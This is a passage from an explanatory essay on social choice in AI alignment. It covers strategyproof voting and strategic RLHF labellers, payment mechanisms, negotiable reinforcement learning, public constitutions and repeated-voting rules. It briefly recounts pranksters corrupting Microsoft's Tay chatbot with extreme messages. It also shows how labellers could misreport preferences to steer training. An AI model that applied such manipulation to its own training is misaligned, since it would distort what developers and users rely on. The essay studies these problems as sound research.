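| Picks the first choice (random dictator) | 51% | 0% | 49% | 0.50 | 100% |
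| Picks the first choice with probability 2/3, otherwise the second | 34% | 33.3% | 32.7% | 0.60 | 66.7% |
| Tosses a coin between the first and second choices | 25.5% | 50% | 24.5% | 0.65 | 50% |

No strategyproof rule that uses rankings and treats all people and all policies alike can give C more than a 50% chance of being chosen. Under a unilateral rule, a second choice can never be more likely to be chosen than a first choice. Holding a vote between two randomly drawn policies gives C only a one-third chance.

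The last column shows that with the coin toss, the group would pick something else half the time even if everyone agreed that A was best. If we require that the group never picks an alternative when everyone prefers another one, only random dictators remain, a corollary that *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) also states. A duple rule fails because its two alternatives may be the ones everyone likes least. A unilateral rule uses only one ballot, so to pick the shared favourite whenever all ballots agree, it must always pick that person's favourite.

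Random dictatorship therefore keeps people honest, but at the cost of ignoring compromises such as C, however good they are.

Relaxing the conditions does not help much. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) considers rules that can pick an alternative even when everyone prefers another. With three alternatives, if the chance of picking such an alternative must never exceed 1 in 30, the rule must be a mixture that is at least 90% random dictatorship.

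We could also require a rule to reward honesty only for people with certain utilities. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) finds that this helps least when people like their first and second choices almost equally, which is when a compromise is most valuable. Suppose three to six people each value their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.8 and 0. A rule that never picks an option when everyone prefers another cannot both give these people no reason to lie and guarantee victory to an option that all but one of them put first.

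A third possibility is to rule out only lies that would benefit the liar whatever their exact utilities are. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) proves that a rule that does this and treats all people alike and all alternatives alike will sometimes choose a lottery when another would be at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

Ties, which are likely when people compare near-identical responses, cause a further problem. The group can break a tie by drawing more ballots, and people still have no reason to lie. But a different lottery may be better for some people and worse for nobody, and *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no other way of handling ties is both efficient and strategyproof.

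### Strategic answers in RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to AI training. In its model, each of k labellers compares a fixed set of responses. A labeller's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and an honest labeller's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. A strategic labeller tries to influence the final system by answering as if they had different weights. The developer wants to maximise average utility.

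Suppose two labellers each care about a different feature. Response a has half a unit of each feature, so it is worth 0.5 to both. Response b has 0.75 units of the first feature and none of the second. A system that maximises total utility gives a. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, a's apparent total falls from 1 to 0.5, below b's total of 0.75, and the system gives b. She gets 0.75 and the other labeller gets nothing. The same kind of lie works against a method that maximises the utility of the worst-off labeller.

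One labeller can do far more damage than this. Suppose she slightly prefers a response that is worthless to everyone else and that scores high on a feature nobody cares about. By claiming to care intensely about that feature, she can make the system choose this response, which loses almost all the achievable welfare.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best average utility, however much data it has. This limit is 50% for two labellers and 1% for 100. Their hard case is like the running example with every labeller in a separate faction. Each labeller has a different favourite worth 1, and they all share a second choice worth almost 1. Any dictator picks their own favourite, which is worth almost nothing to the others.

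The proof for lotteries has a gap because it considers only dictators and duple rules. Gibbard's theorem also allows other unilateral rules, such as a coin toss between the first and second choices on a random ballot, which would pick the shared option half the time. The bound still holds if there are enough possible responses. If each person ranks the shared option hundredth, behind 99 responses that no one else values, a unilateral rule that treats all responses alike gives it at most a 1% chance.

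To do better in less extreme cases, they propose an algorithm called *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, where an MLE is the set of weights that best fits one labeller's answers:

1. The developer estimates each labeller's weights separately, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, the developer takes the median of the labellers' weights.
3. The system follows the policy with the best worst-case result over all medians within the margins of error.

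The median discourages exaggeration. If your weight is already above the median, raising it further does not change the median. The proof assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others. Only the sign of each median then matters, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. Errors in the estimates leave a small incentive to lie, but the upper bound on that incentive halves if each labeller answers four times as many comparisons.

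In the earlier version of the running example with detail and warmth, everyone wants more warmth. The weight on detail is 0.2 for each of the 51 and −0.8 for each of the 49. The median is 0.2, so the system gives as much detail as it can, which is policy A. But the average weight is −0.29, so a warm answer without any detail would be better on average. It would be worth 0.6 to each of the 51 and 1.6 to each of the 49, while A is worth 1 and 0. The method gives people no reason to lie because it ignores how much the 49 dislike detail.

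According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, the algorithm approaches the best average utility as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. Their argument requires the median weight to approach the average weight. This happens if the weights are spread symmetrically around their average, but not in the running example, where adding more people in the same proportions would not close the gap between the median and the average.

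Groups can also coordinate their reports. Feffer's *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) summarises his work with Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton on systems that average people's weights. Even if everyone is honest, a minority of 30% gets its way in less than 30% of decisions, and in almost none if its preferences are nearly opposite to the majority's. If both groups are strategic, a large enough majority can cancel out the minority's reports and get its way every time, as long as the two groups' true preferences are similar enough. Using the median weight for each feature stops individuals from manipulating the result, but Feffer notes that groups still can.

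### Following a random labeller

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* studies how to combine preferences once people have reported them, leaving aside how to estimate them. It assumes that utilities are weighted sums of features. A developer can then settle each choice between two responses by a separate vote that counts only which response each person prefers. This is strategyproof, and one version follows a randomly drawn person each time. The developer doesn't need a separate model for every person, because one model's random variation can reproduce the draw, at least approximately.

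The paper proves that ordinary RLHF does this if people answer without noise, the training comparisons match the choices the system will face, and everyone labels the same share of each comparison. RLHF is then strategyproof. In this model, if 51% of people prefer a response, the system tends to give it about 51% of the time, so each honest answer moves the system slightly in the direction that person wants. If the three pairs of policies in the running example come up equally often, the probabilities match the second row of the lottery table. But if the developer optimises so hard that the highest score always wins, people can still gain by lying, as in the examples of manipulation above, because a small lead then decides the outcome.

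Random dictatorship can also lose nearly all the welfare a system could add. The paper measures welfare gains relative to a model that chooses between two responses at random, and proves that a random dictator's share of the best possible gain can be arbitrarily close to zero. It can even be negative. Suppose 99 people each prefer x to y by one unit, and one person prefers y to x by 200. Choosing y gives the higher total welfare, but the random dictator picks x 99% of the time, so it does worse than a coin toss.

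The researchers did not find such extreme preferences in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. On kidneys and food, people's preferences mostly had the same direction but differed in strength. Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare in all four datasets. But among the 2,387 people who had compared language model responses, random dictatorship, RLHF and the policy with the highest total welfare each left some people worse off than random answers would have.

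### Paying for influence

Strategyproof voting rules make little use of how strongly people feel, because people could exaggerate without penalty. Economists often solve this problem with payments. Under the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism*, people report how much money each alternative is worth to them, and the group picks the alternative with the highest total. Anyone whose report changes the result pays an amount equal to the loss this causes the others.

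If one unit of utility is worth $100 to everyone in the running example, honest reports total $8,000 for C, $5,100 for A and $4,900 for B. C wins and nobody pays, because no single person's report changes the result. One of the 51 could make A win by exaggerating, but would have to pay $2,920 for a gain of $20.

However, the mechanism measures utility by willingness to pay. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is difficult when people have unequal wealth. If the 49 are poorer and can offer only a tenth as much, C's total falls to $4,472 and A wins. Coordinated lies can also defeat the mechanism. If two of the 51 each overstate the value of A by $3,000, A wins and neither pays, because A would still have won if either one alone had not reported.

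Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several proposals for using payments in RLHF but think payments are often impractical. Researchers have trained neural networks to set payments in auctions while limiting *regret*, the most that anyone could gain by lying. An and Du warn that this training can miss the most profitable lies, so a mechanism may seem strategyproof when it is not. Without money, people could gain influence over one decision by giving up influence over others, but this is impossible when there is only one decision.

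### Learning from costly actions

People may also reveal what they want by giving something up to get it. In an *assistance game*, a robot helps a person whose preferences it must infer from what the person does. An earlier paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this to several people with different preferences. Each person first acts alone, and the robot then acts for the whole group. If people care only about what the robot does later, Gibbard's theorem applies and they may act misleadingly. A computer can quickly calculate a misleading demonstration for a common learning method.

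But people have less reason to lie if they have to live with the results of their own actions. Let β now be the importance of those results relative to the robot's later choice. One of the 49 who acts as if C were their favourite gives up 0.2β and can gain at most 0.8 from the robot's choice, so this lie is never worthwhile when β is above 4. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that in a plurality vote among three people with three alternatives, the share of a voter's possible utilities that create an opportunity for manipulation falls from one-third when β is zero to one-ninth when β is 1.

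This works best when the group's decision matters little compared with people's own actions. A lasting AI policy is likely to matter a lot compared with those actions, and people who only click on the response they prefer lose almost nothing by answering falsely.

Honest actions may also reveal only people's favourites. In the running example, the robot would see 51 people choose A and 49 choose B, but learn nothing about C. Fickinger and colleagues therefore let people act several times but reward each action only once per person. Impatient people take their favourite first and their second choice next, which reveals their ranking. Half the time, the robot picks an action at random. Otherwise, it uses a lottery in which a first choice counts for 1 point, a second for 1/2 and a third for 1/3. This would give C a probability of about 30%.

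### Do people misreport in practice?

These results show when annotators would benefit from lying, but not how often they lie. Fickinger and colleagues give the real-world example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations with users. In less than 24 hours, pranksters taught it to make racist comments by sending it many extreme messages. Fickinger and colleagues think this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages would have had consequences for the senders.

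Tay's users exaggerated to influence what a system learned, as the theory predicts. But they wanted entertainment, and they were not annotators comparing responses, so the case is weak evidence of how common misreporting is in RLHF. Misreporting would also be hard to detect, because one of the 49 who falsely ranks C above B gives the same answers as someone who sincerely prefers C. A paid annotator may not care how the system behaves, and one person among thousands will rarely change the result. An organised group has more reason to misreport, especially when opinion is as evenly split as in the running example.

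## What if one objective is chosen once but governs many acts?

When one objective governs millions of acts, a single agreement can decide some of them in one side's favor and some in the other's. This case therefore lies between a one-shot decision and a series of votes.

### Trading across issues

Suppose the 51 and the 49 must also decide how their assistant handles legal questions. On each issue, it can answer in full or refer the user to a professional. The 51 want full answers on both and the 49 want referrals on both, but the 51 care more about medicines and the 49 about law. Each person gains 3 if their side wins the issue they care about more, and 1 if it wins the other.

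| How the group decides | Each of the 51 | Each of the 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each issue | 4 | 0 |
| Separate coin flip for each issue | 2 on average | 2 on average |
| Package in which each side wins its important issue | 3 | 3 |

The package is better than the coin flips because each side gives up something worth 1 to it and gets something worth 3. It also removes the one-in-four chance that each side has of losing both issues with coin flips.

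The 51 would still prefer to win both issues, and in a majority vote on whole packages, full answers on both would win by 51 to 49. The trade therefore needs a rule that limits the majority, such as the proportional veto core. Under this rule, the 51 can veto two of the four possible packages and the 49 can veto one. The 49 veto the package that gives them nothing and the 51 veto the two they like least, which leaves only the trade.

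A good compromise can be even better than a trade. If we rescale the stakes so that winning both issues is worth 1, the package is worth 0.75 to everyone. A compromise like C on both issues would be worth 0.8 to everyone. If the stakes were 9 and 1 instead of 3 and 1, the package would be worth 0.9, more than the compromise.

When people care equally about every question, they have nothing to trade, but a policy can still divide the questions between them. If the assistant flips a fair coin between A and B for each of 10,000 questions about medicines, each side will almost certainly get its preferred answer on 48% to 52% of them. A single coin flip for the whole policy would leave one side with none. Average utility is the same in both cases. Dividing the questions helps only people who care about the answers as a whole, and someone who asks one question still faces one coin flip.

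### Whole policies as the alternatives

With thousands of situations, nobody could list the possible trades by hand, so Alamdari and colleagues treat whole policies as the alternatives and adapt voting rules to choose among them. Rules such as Borda's are difficult to apply here because they count alternatives, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations, or is infinite if policies can choose actions at random.

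One solution is to measure volume instead of counting policies. A policy can be described by how often it leads the system to perform each act in each situation. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A person's average reward from a policy is the sum of its frequencies, each multiplied by the person's reward for that act in that situation. The policy's rank for that person is the share of the solid's volume made up of policies the person likes less.

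The running example has one situation and three acts, so the solid is a triangle with corners A, B and C. Each of the 51 finds C exactly as good as a policy that follows A 80% of the time and B 20%. The line from C to that policy divides the triangle into a worse part with 80% of the area and a better part with 20%. C therefore ranks above 80% of all policies for each of the 51 and, by the same argument, for each of the 49.

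If we add up these ranks over all 100 people, as Borda's rule does, C gets 80 points, A gets 51 and B gets 49. No mixture of the three does better than C. Borda's rule applied to just the three policies picked A by 102 points to 100. The result changes because people's rankings of mixtures reflect how strong their preferences are. The proportional veto core also uses volumes. It contains C and mixtures that replace C with A up to about 22% of the time or with B up to about 20%, so everyone gets at least 0.62.

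Alamdari and colleagues also adapt a guarantee called *quantile fairness*. A policy is q-quantile fair if everyone likes it at least as much as a share q of all policies. They prove that a policy with q of at least 1/e, or about 37%, always exists, however many people there are. The proof uses the solid's centre of gravity. By a theorem of Branko Grünbaum, any flat cut through this point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. The policies a person likes exactly as much as the central one lie on such a cut, so everyone ranks the central policy above at least 1/e of the rest. In the running example, the centre is an equal mixture of A, B and C. Everyone values it at 0.6 and ranks it above 45% of policies.

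A guaranteed rank may be worth very little. Suppose there are 1,000 possible acts, and two people each value a different act at 1 and all the others at 0. Choosing all 1,000 acts equally often satisfies the guarantee but gives each person only 0.001 on average, while alternating between the two valued acts gives each 0.5. Alamdari and colleagues therefore recommend searching for the policy with the highest q. In the running example, this *max-quantile* rule picks C.

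These methods need no common scale of utility, but near-duplicates can still distort their results. If the developer adds ten paraphrases of A as separate acts, most of the volume consists of policies that nearly always follow some version of A. C then ranks above only 8.6% of policies for each of the 51. The max-quantile rule therefore follows A about 78% of the time and C the rest, which cuts the utility of each of the 49 from 0.8 to about 0.18.

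Some of the rules are also hard to compute. Unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false, no fast method can always find the policy that is the favourite of the most people, or even get reasonably close. The max-quantile rule is much easier to compute if we can measure volumes. Alamdari and colleagues estimated the necessary shares in their experiment by drawing 500,000 random policies.

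The experiment involved a system that could inspect at most one of five warehouses at a time. People cared about different warehouses, and their rewards were on randomly chosen scales. The table shows inequality between people's normalised rewards, measured by the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone gets the same:

| Rule | Five people, one warehouse each | Ten people, random sets of warehouses |
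|---|---|---|
| Largest total reward | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Best for the worst-off | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Borda by volume | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The first two rules did badly mainly because they compared rewards on different scales. The experiment did not include a sum of rewards normalised to between 0 and 1, which would have been a harder test. The environment had only 243 situations and six acts, so the results are weak evidence about whether the method would work for a language model.

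A developer also has to choose the objective without asking everyone about every situation. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, models this by drawing random pairs of a person and an issue and asking each person about the issue they are paired with. For yes-or-no issues, the group picks the policy that agrees with the most answers. Qiu proves that, if the sample is large enough, this policy will probably also come close to the highest possible agreement with the views of the whole population. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many answers, and a more flexible system needs more. But in the two-issue example, majority voting agrees with 51% of people's views and the trade with only 50%, so this method would give the 51 everything.

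### When people expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem, which yields a fixed weighted sum of utilities, assumes that people agree about probabilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies cases where they disagree. In his example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one.

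If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Although neither cares about the colour, both prefer a policy that depends on it, because they are in effect making a bet.

To see how the weights change, suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights of 0.5:

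1. A policy is efficient if nobody could expect more without somebody else expecting less. Critch shows that an efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of what each person expects, by that person's own forecasts.
2. Alice gives red a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1. The case of a red cake therefore adds 0.5 × 0.9 × (Alice's utility) + 0.5 × 0.1 × (Bob's utility) to the sum.
3. What the robot does with a green cake has no effect on this amount. So if it sees red, it should act as if Alice's weight were 0.45 and Bob's 0.05. If we rescale them to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

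In general, a person's weight after some observations is proportional to

(original weight) × (probability that the person's forecasts gave to those observations).

The calculation has the same form as Bayesian updating, the standard way of revising beliefs in light of evidence, but it changes the weight the system gives to each person's utility as well as to their forecasts. No fixed weights can produce the bet. With fixed weights, the robot always cuts the cake in half if Alice has between one-third and two-thirds of the total weight. Outside that range, one of the two people expects less than they would from the bet.

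*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) derives Harsanyi's fixed sum as the special case in which people have the same beliefs. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) also built a simple agent that follows the rule and observed how it behaved in a simple environment.

The result is less attractive in the running example. Suppose the 51 are 90% sure that the assistant's number of users will double within a year, and the 49 are 90% sure that it will not. Nobody's utilities depend on whether it doubles. If the group agrees to bet on the outcome, following A if the number doubles and B otherwise, all 100 people expect a utility of 0.9, more than they would get from C. But total utility will be either 51 or 49, while C would have provided 80. The bet's expected total utility is lower than C's whatever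 probability one assigns to doubling. Everyone prefers the bet only because the two groups disagree about how likely doubling is.

Whether this is a good reason to reject the bet depends on whether the group should respect people's own forecasts or look for a better one. Critch assumes each side already knows what the other believes and has decided not to change its mind. He notes that in practice one side may have information the other lacks, and the two could trade that information for influence before agreeing on a policy.

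The effect can also grow over many observations. Suppose one group gives an outcome a probability of 60% each time and the other gives it 40%. If everyone starts with equal weight and the outcome happens in 60 of 100 cases, each person in the first group ends up with about 3,300 times the weight of each person in the second. A system that settles such bets for long enough could give almost no weight to people whose forecasts were only moderately worse.

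### Would the losers keep the agreement?

Everyone has a reason to sign the agreement before the result is known, but the losers would rather start again afterwards. With no future decisions to protect, they have nothing to gain by staying. Critch and Russell write that bets of this kind might make negotiations more successful, provided that people still uphold the agreement once they know who has won.

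The group can limit the bet to what the losers would accept. Suppose the losers can leave the agreement and force a uniform draw among A, B and C. The winners can then get at most 0.85 each, as in the earlier bargain under that threat, and the losers get 0.6. Beforehand, each person expects 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.825, so the gain over C shrinks from 0.1 to 0.025. If the losers could insist on C itself, there would be no bet.

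Critch wants to make shared systems attractive enough that rival countries do not race to build their own. Agreements between such countries would also be the hardest to keep, because a country that lost most of its influence over a very powerful system would have a strong reason to break the agreement. Critch lists other unsolved problems: the theorem does not determine the original weights, a policy that ignores one person entirely counts as efficient, and people may misreport their forecasts to gain influence.

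### Constitutions written by the public

Some developers have asked the public about the principles an AI's objective should contain, though none has yet tried to write an objective that settles bets. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 US adults. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, except that it excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, 275 remained.

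The researchers then used participants' voting patterns to sort them into two opinion groups. Each statement's score, called *group-aware consensus*, was

(share of group 1 who agree) × (share of group 2 who agree),

with the shares estimated from the votes. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score that qualified was 0.723.

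A statement can score 0.723 only if at least 72% of each group agree with it, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is not quite right to criticise the process as a kind of majority rule. If the 51 and the 49 were the two opinion groups, A and B would each score 0, while C would score 1 if everyone agreed with it. But a minority has this protection only if it forms its own opinion group. If 5% of a group disagree with a statement, its score falls by only about 5%.

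The method also misses trades. In the two-issue example, a different group opposes each half of the package, so both halves score 0 and neither enters the constitution. A list of statements that everyone likes gives the system no instructions on the questions that divide people. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict.

They trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public's constitution emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The models scored about the same on tests of language (72.3% and 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It was also slightly less representative of Americans' political opinions across the whole spectrum,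 probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow each principle. The experiment therefore shows that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but not that the model follows the principles the public asked for.

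OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later survey about the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible responses to between 5 and 20 prompts. OpenAI asked one of its models to rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

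An average agreement of 80% could mean that everyone agreed with most of the rankings, or that a fifth of people disagreed with nearly all of them. OpenAI focused on shared preferences and left the disagreements for future research. Researchers and AI models turned the answers into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. It did not ask participants whether they approved of the final proposals. The survey let people advise the company but did not guarantee that any group would influence the outcome.

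### Amendment and permanence

Developers revise these documents. OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024, and its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major update in February 2025. Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*, a catalogue page, links to a version from October 2025, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list another update in August 2026. These versions are eight to ten months apart, though there may have been others in between. Anthropic has revised its constitution less often. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), the company published the original in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026, partly because Claude had trouble applying the old guidelines to new situations.

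If people can amend an objective, choosing it is no longer strictly a one-shot decision. The losers can try to change the next version, and the developer can correct mistakes that nobody foresaw. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company usually describes the behaviour it wants up to three months ahead, and that it changes the Model Spec in response to public feedback, problems found in testing and new capabilities.

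But amendments can also undo a bargain. Suppose the 51 and the 49 agree to the two-issue trade, and a majority can later change one issue at a time. The 51 can then take back the legal questions, which raises their own utility from 3 to 4 and lowers that of the 49 from 3 to 0. The trade is better for the 49 than separate coin flips only if it lasts for more than two-thirds of the intended period, so they have no reason to accept it if they expect the majority to break it sooner. A majority that loses a bet about the future could likewise vote to cancel it.

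The group could protect such agreements by requiring both sides to consent to any amendment, but then the side that benefits from a mistake could block its correction. A more limited rule would let the developer correct errors and add guidance for new situations, but require both sides' consent to change who gets their way on which issues. Someone would still have to decide which amendments need that consent.

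Who makes the amendments also matters. Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from different parts of the company approves the final version. The people OpenAI surveyed in 2025 have no vote on later versions, and those whose views lost get no extra weight the next time.

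## How does repetition let groups take turns?

A group that decides repeatedly can give more weight to the people who lost earlier votes. This helps most when no good compromise exists, so let c be 0.4 in the running example. If the group decides once, the best it can do for both sides at the same time is C, which gives everyone 0.4. Over 100 rounds, it can follow A 51 times and B 49 times, which gives everyone more than that on average:

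| How the group decides over 100 rounds | Average utility for each of the 51 | Average utility for each of the 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote in every round | 1 | 0 |
| C in every round | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| One lottery at the start, 51% A and 49% B | 1 or 0 (expected 0.51) | 0 or 1 (expected 0.49) |
| A new lottery in every round | usually 0.41 to 0.61 | usually 0.39 to 0.59 |
| A in 51 rounds, B in 49 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

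A single lottery at the start has the same expected utilities as taking turns, but it leaves one side with nothing for all 100 rounds. A new lottery each round removes most of this risk, and a fixed schedule removes all of it. Repetition makes no difference under majority voting, because the same 51 people win every time.

Taking turns is a mistake when a good compromise exists. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) gives an example in which two people must settle two issues. On each issue, an extreme option gives one of them 1 and the other nothing, while a compromise gives both 2/3. If each person decides one issue, each gets a total of 1, but if they compromise on both issues, each gets 4/3. In the running example, everyone prefers C in every round when c is above 0.51.

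### Rules that remember past votes

The 51 and the 49 could agree on a schedule. A schedule is harder to set when the options change from week to week, or when people who agree on one decision disagree on the next. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) proposes rules for such cases. In each round, everyone approves one or more options, and the rule uses the record of past decisions to pick one. A voter *wins* a round if the rule picks an option they approved.

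Most of his rules give each voter a weight, which starts at 1, and choose the option whose supporters have the largest total weight. Under *Perpetual PAV*, a voter's weight is 1 divided by one more than their number of wins. Under *Perpetual Reset*, it rises by 1 after every loss and returns to 1 after a win. Lackner tests the rules against three conditions:

- *Simple proportionality.* If n people vote n times and each always approves the same single option, every option wins as many rounds as it has supporters.
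- *Independence of uncontroversial decisions.* Adding a round in which everyone agrees on an option must not change the other results. Otherwise, someone could influence the outcome by putting trivial questions on the agenda.
- *Bounded dry spells.* There is a limit, which may depend on the number of voters, to how many times in a row anyone can lose.

| Rule | Simple proportionality | Independence of uncontroversial decisions | Bounded dry spells |
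|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals in each round | no | yes | no |
| Perpetual PAV | yes | no | no |
| Perpetual Reset | no | no | yes |
| Perpetual Consensus | yes | yes | yes |

Under Perpetual PAV, past agreement can make a minority wait much longer for its turn. Suppose three people agree in the first 99 rounds, so that each has a weight of 1/100. From then on, persons 1 and 2 vote for x, and person 3 votes for y. Every win for x lowers the weights of persons 1 and 2, but their combined weight stays above 1/100 until x has won 100 times. Person 3 therefore loses at least 100 rounds in a row. Without the 99 rounds of agreement, person 3 would have won by the third round at the latest.

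Lackner and Maly (2021) prove in *Perpetual Voting* that this problem is general. If a voter's weight depends only on how often they have won, or only on how often they have lost, that voter can lose arbitrarily many times in a row, because the total does not record when the wins or losses happened. Rules of either kind can meet at most one of the three conditions.

*Perpetual Consensus* meets all three, but it is harder to explain to voters. After every round, each person's weight rises by 1, and the winners pay a total of n, split equally. In a unanimous round everyone gains 1 and pays 1, so nothing changes. With two people against one, the winners of the first round end up with weights of 0.5 each and the loser with 2, so the loser wins the second round. (People whose weight has fallen to zero or below don't count until it recovers.)

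The limits on losing streaks are fairly loose in a large group. For 100 people, Lackner proves that nobody loses 198 times in a row under Perpetual Reset or 2,575 times in a row under Perpetual Consensus. If the group votes weekly, those streaks would last almost four years and about 50 years. He does not know whether the Perpetual Consensus limit can be lowered substantially.

### Sequential Phragmén

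The Swedish mathematician Lars Edvard Phragmén proposed a voting method for parliamentary elections in 1894, and Lackner and Maly later adapted it to repeated decisions. Under this rule, *Sequential Phragmén*, the supporters of each chosen option share a load of 1. The group picks the option whose supporters would have the lowest load afterward.

More exactly, the rule calculates a level for each option. If a set S of the option's supporters shares the new load so that they all end up with the same amount, this level is

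(total load already on S + 1) / (number of people in S).

For each option, the rule uses the set S of supporters that gives the lowest level, which can leave out supporters whose load is already high. It then picks the option with the lowest level and raises the load of everyone in that option's S to that level.

Suppose persons 1 and 2 always approve x, and person 3 always approves y:

| Round | Level for x | Level for y | Winner | Loads afterwards (persons 1, 2, 3) |
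|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0 + 0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 | 0 + 1 = 1 | x | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 2 | (0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/2 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | tie, broken in favour of x | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | (1 + 1 + 1)/2 = 1.5 | 0 + 1 = 1 | y | 1, 1, 1 |

Everyone now has the same load, so the pattern repeats and x wins two-thirds of the rounds. If y wins the tie in the second round, the order is x, y, x, but the totals are the same.

In the running example, A's level after its k-th win is k/51 and B's is k/49, so the two policies alternate almost perfectly. After 100 rounds, A has won 51 times and B 49 times. This assumes that people approve only their favourite. If all 100 also approve C, its level in the first round is 1/100, and it wins every round. The rule then counts everyone as fully satisfied, even though C is worth only 0.4 to them. Approvals don't record whether a compromise is worth 0.4 or 0.8, so people have to judge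 for themselves whether C is better than taking turns.

### What a group can be guaranteed over time

*Fair Public Decision Making* gives its guarantees to individuals. Each person's *proportional share* is 1/n of the utility they would get if they could decide every issue alone. No method can always guarantee this share, since two people who disagree on a single indivisible issue cannot each get half of it. But it is always possible to guarantee that each person either gets their share or would get it if one issue changed in their favour.

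In a group of 100, however, each member's proportional share is worth only one round in 100. A minority of 49 who all want the same thing has a claim to much more. Chandak and colleagues therefore define guarantees for every group of voters who agree, without anyone listing the groups in advance. A group *agrees* in a round if all its members approve at least one common option. If a share α of the voters agree in k rounds, the group deserves α × k decisions, rounded down. The 49 deserve 49 of 100 decisions if they always agree, and 24 if they agree in only half the rounds.

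Two standards for whether a group has received the decisions it deserves differ in what they count. *Proportional justified representation* (PJR) counts every decision that at least one member approves. *Extended justified representation* (EJR) is stricter and requires a single member to approve the full number of decisions. Suppose four people vote in eight rounds. Person 1 always approves a and b, person 2 always approves a and c, and the other two approve none of these. Persons 1 and 2 are half of the voters and always agree on a, so they deserve four decisions. Picking b twice and c twice meets PJR for this pair, but EJR rules it out because each of them wins only two rounds. Picking a four times instead would give both of them four wins.

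Chandak and colleagues prove that Sequential Phragmén satisfies PJR. The argument is easy to follow in the running example:

1. Suppose the 49 had won only 48 of the 100 rounds. Their total load would then be at most 48.
2. One more win for B would have brought this total to at most 49, or 1 per person. B's level was therefore never above 1.
3. The rule always picks the option with the lowest level, so A can never have won at a level above 1. The 51 therefore carry a total load of at most 51.
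4. But they won 52 rounds, and each created a load of 1. This is a contradiction, so the 49 must have won at least 49 times.

This guarantee can't be made much stronger. Chandak and colleagues show that if even slightly smaller groups could claim the same number of decisions, in some cases no sequence of decisions would satisfy every claim.

### How much a rule needs to know in advance

Chandak and colleagues compare sequential Phragmén, which needs no information about future rounds, with two rules that do. The *method of equal shares* requires the number of rounds, T, in advance. It gives each of the n people a budget of 1 and charges n/T for each decision. An option's supporters split its price as equally as their remaining budgets allow, and the group picks the option whose largest individual payment is smallest. *Proportional Approval Voting* requires everyone's votes for every round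 in advance. It picks the sequence of decisions that maximises a total score, to which a person with w wins contributes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/w, so each additional win for the same person adds less.

| Rule | Must know in advance | Guarantee for groups that agree in every round | Guarantee for groups that agree in only some rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | nothing | PJR | PJR |
| Method of equal shares | the number of rounds | EJR | none of these |
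| Proportional Approval Voting | all votes in all rounds | EJR | EJR |

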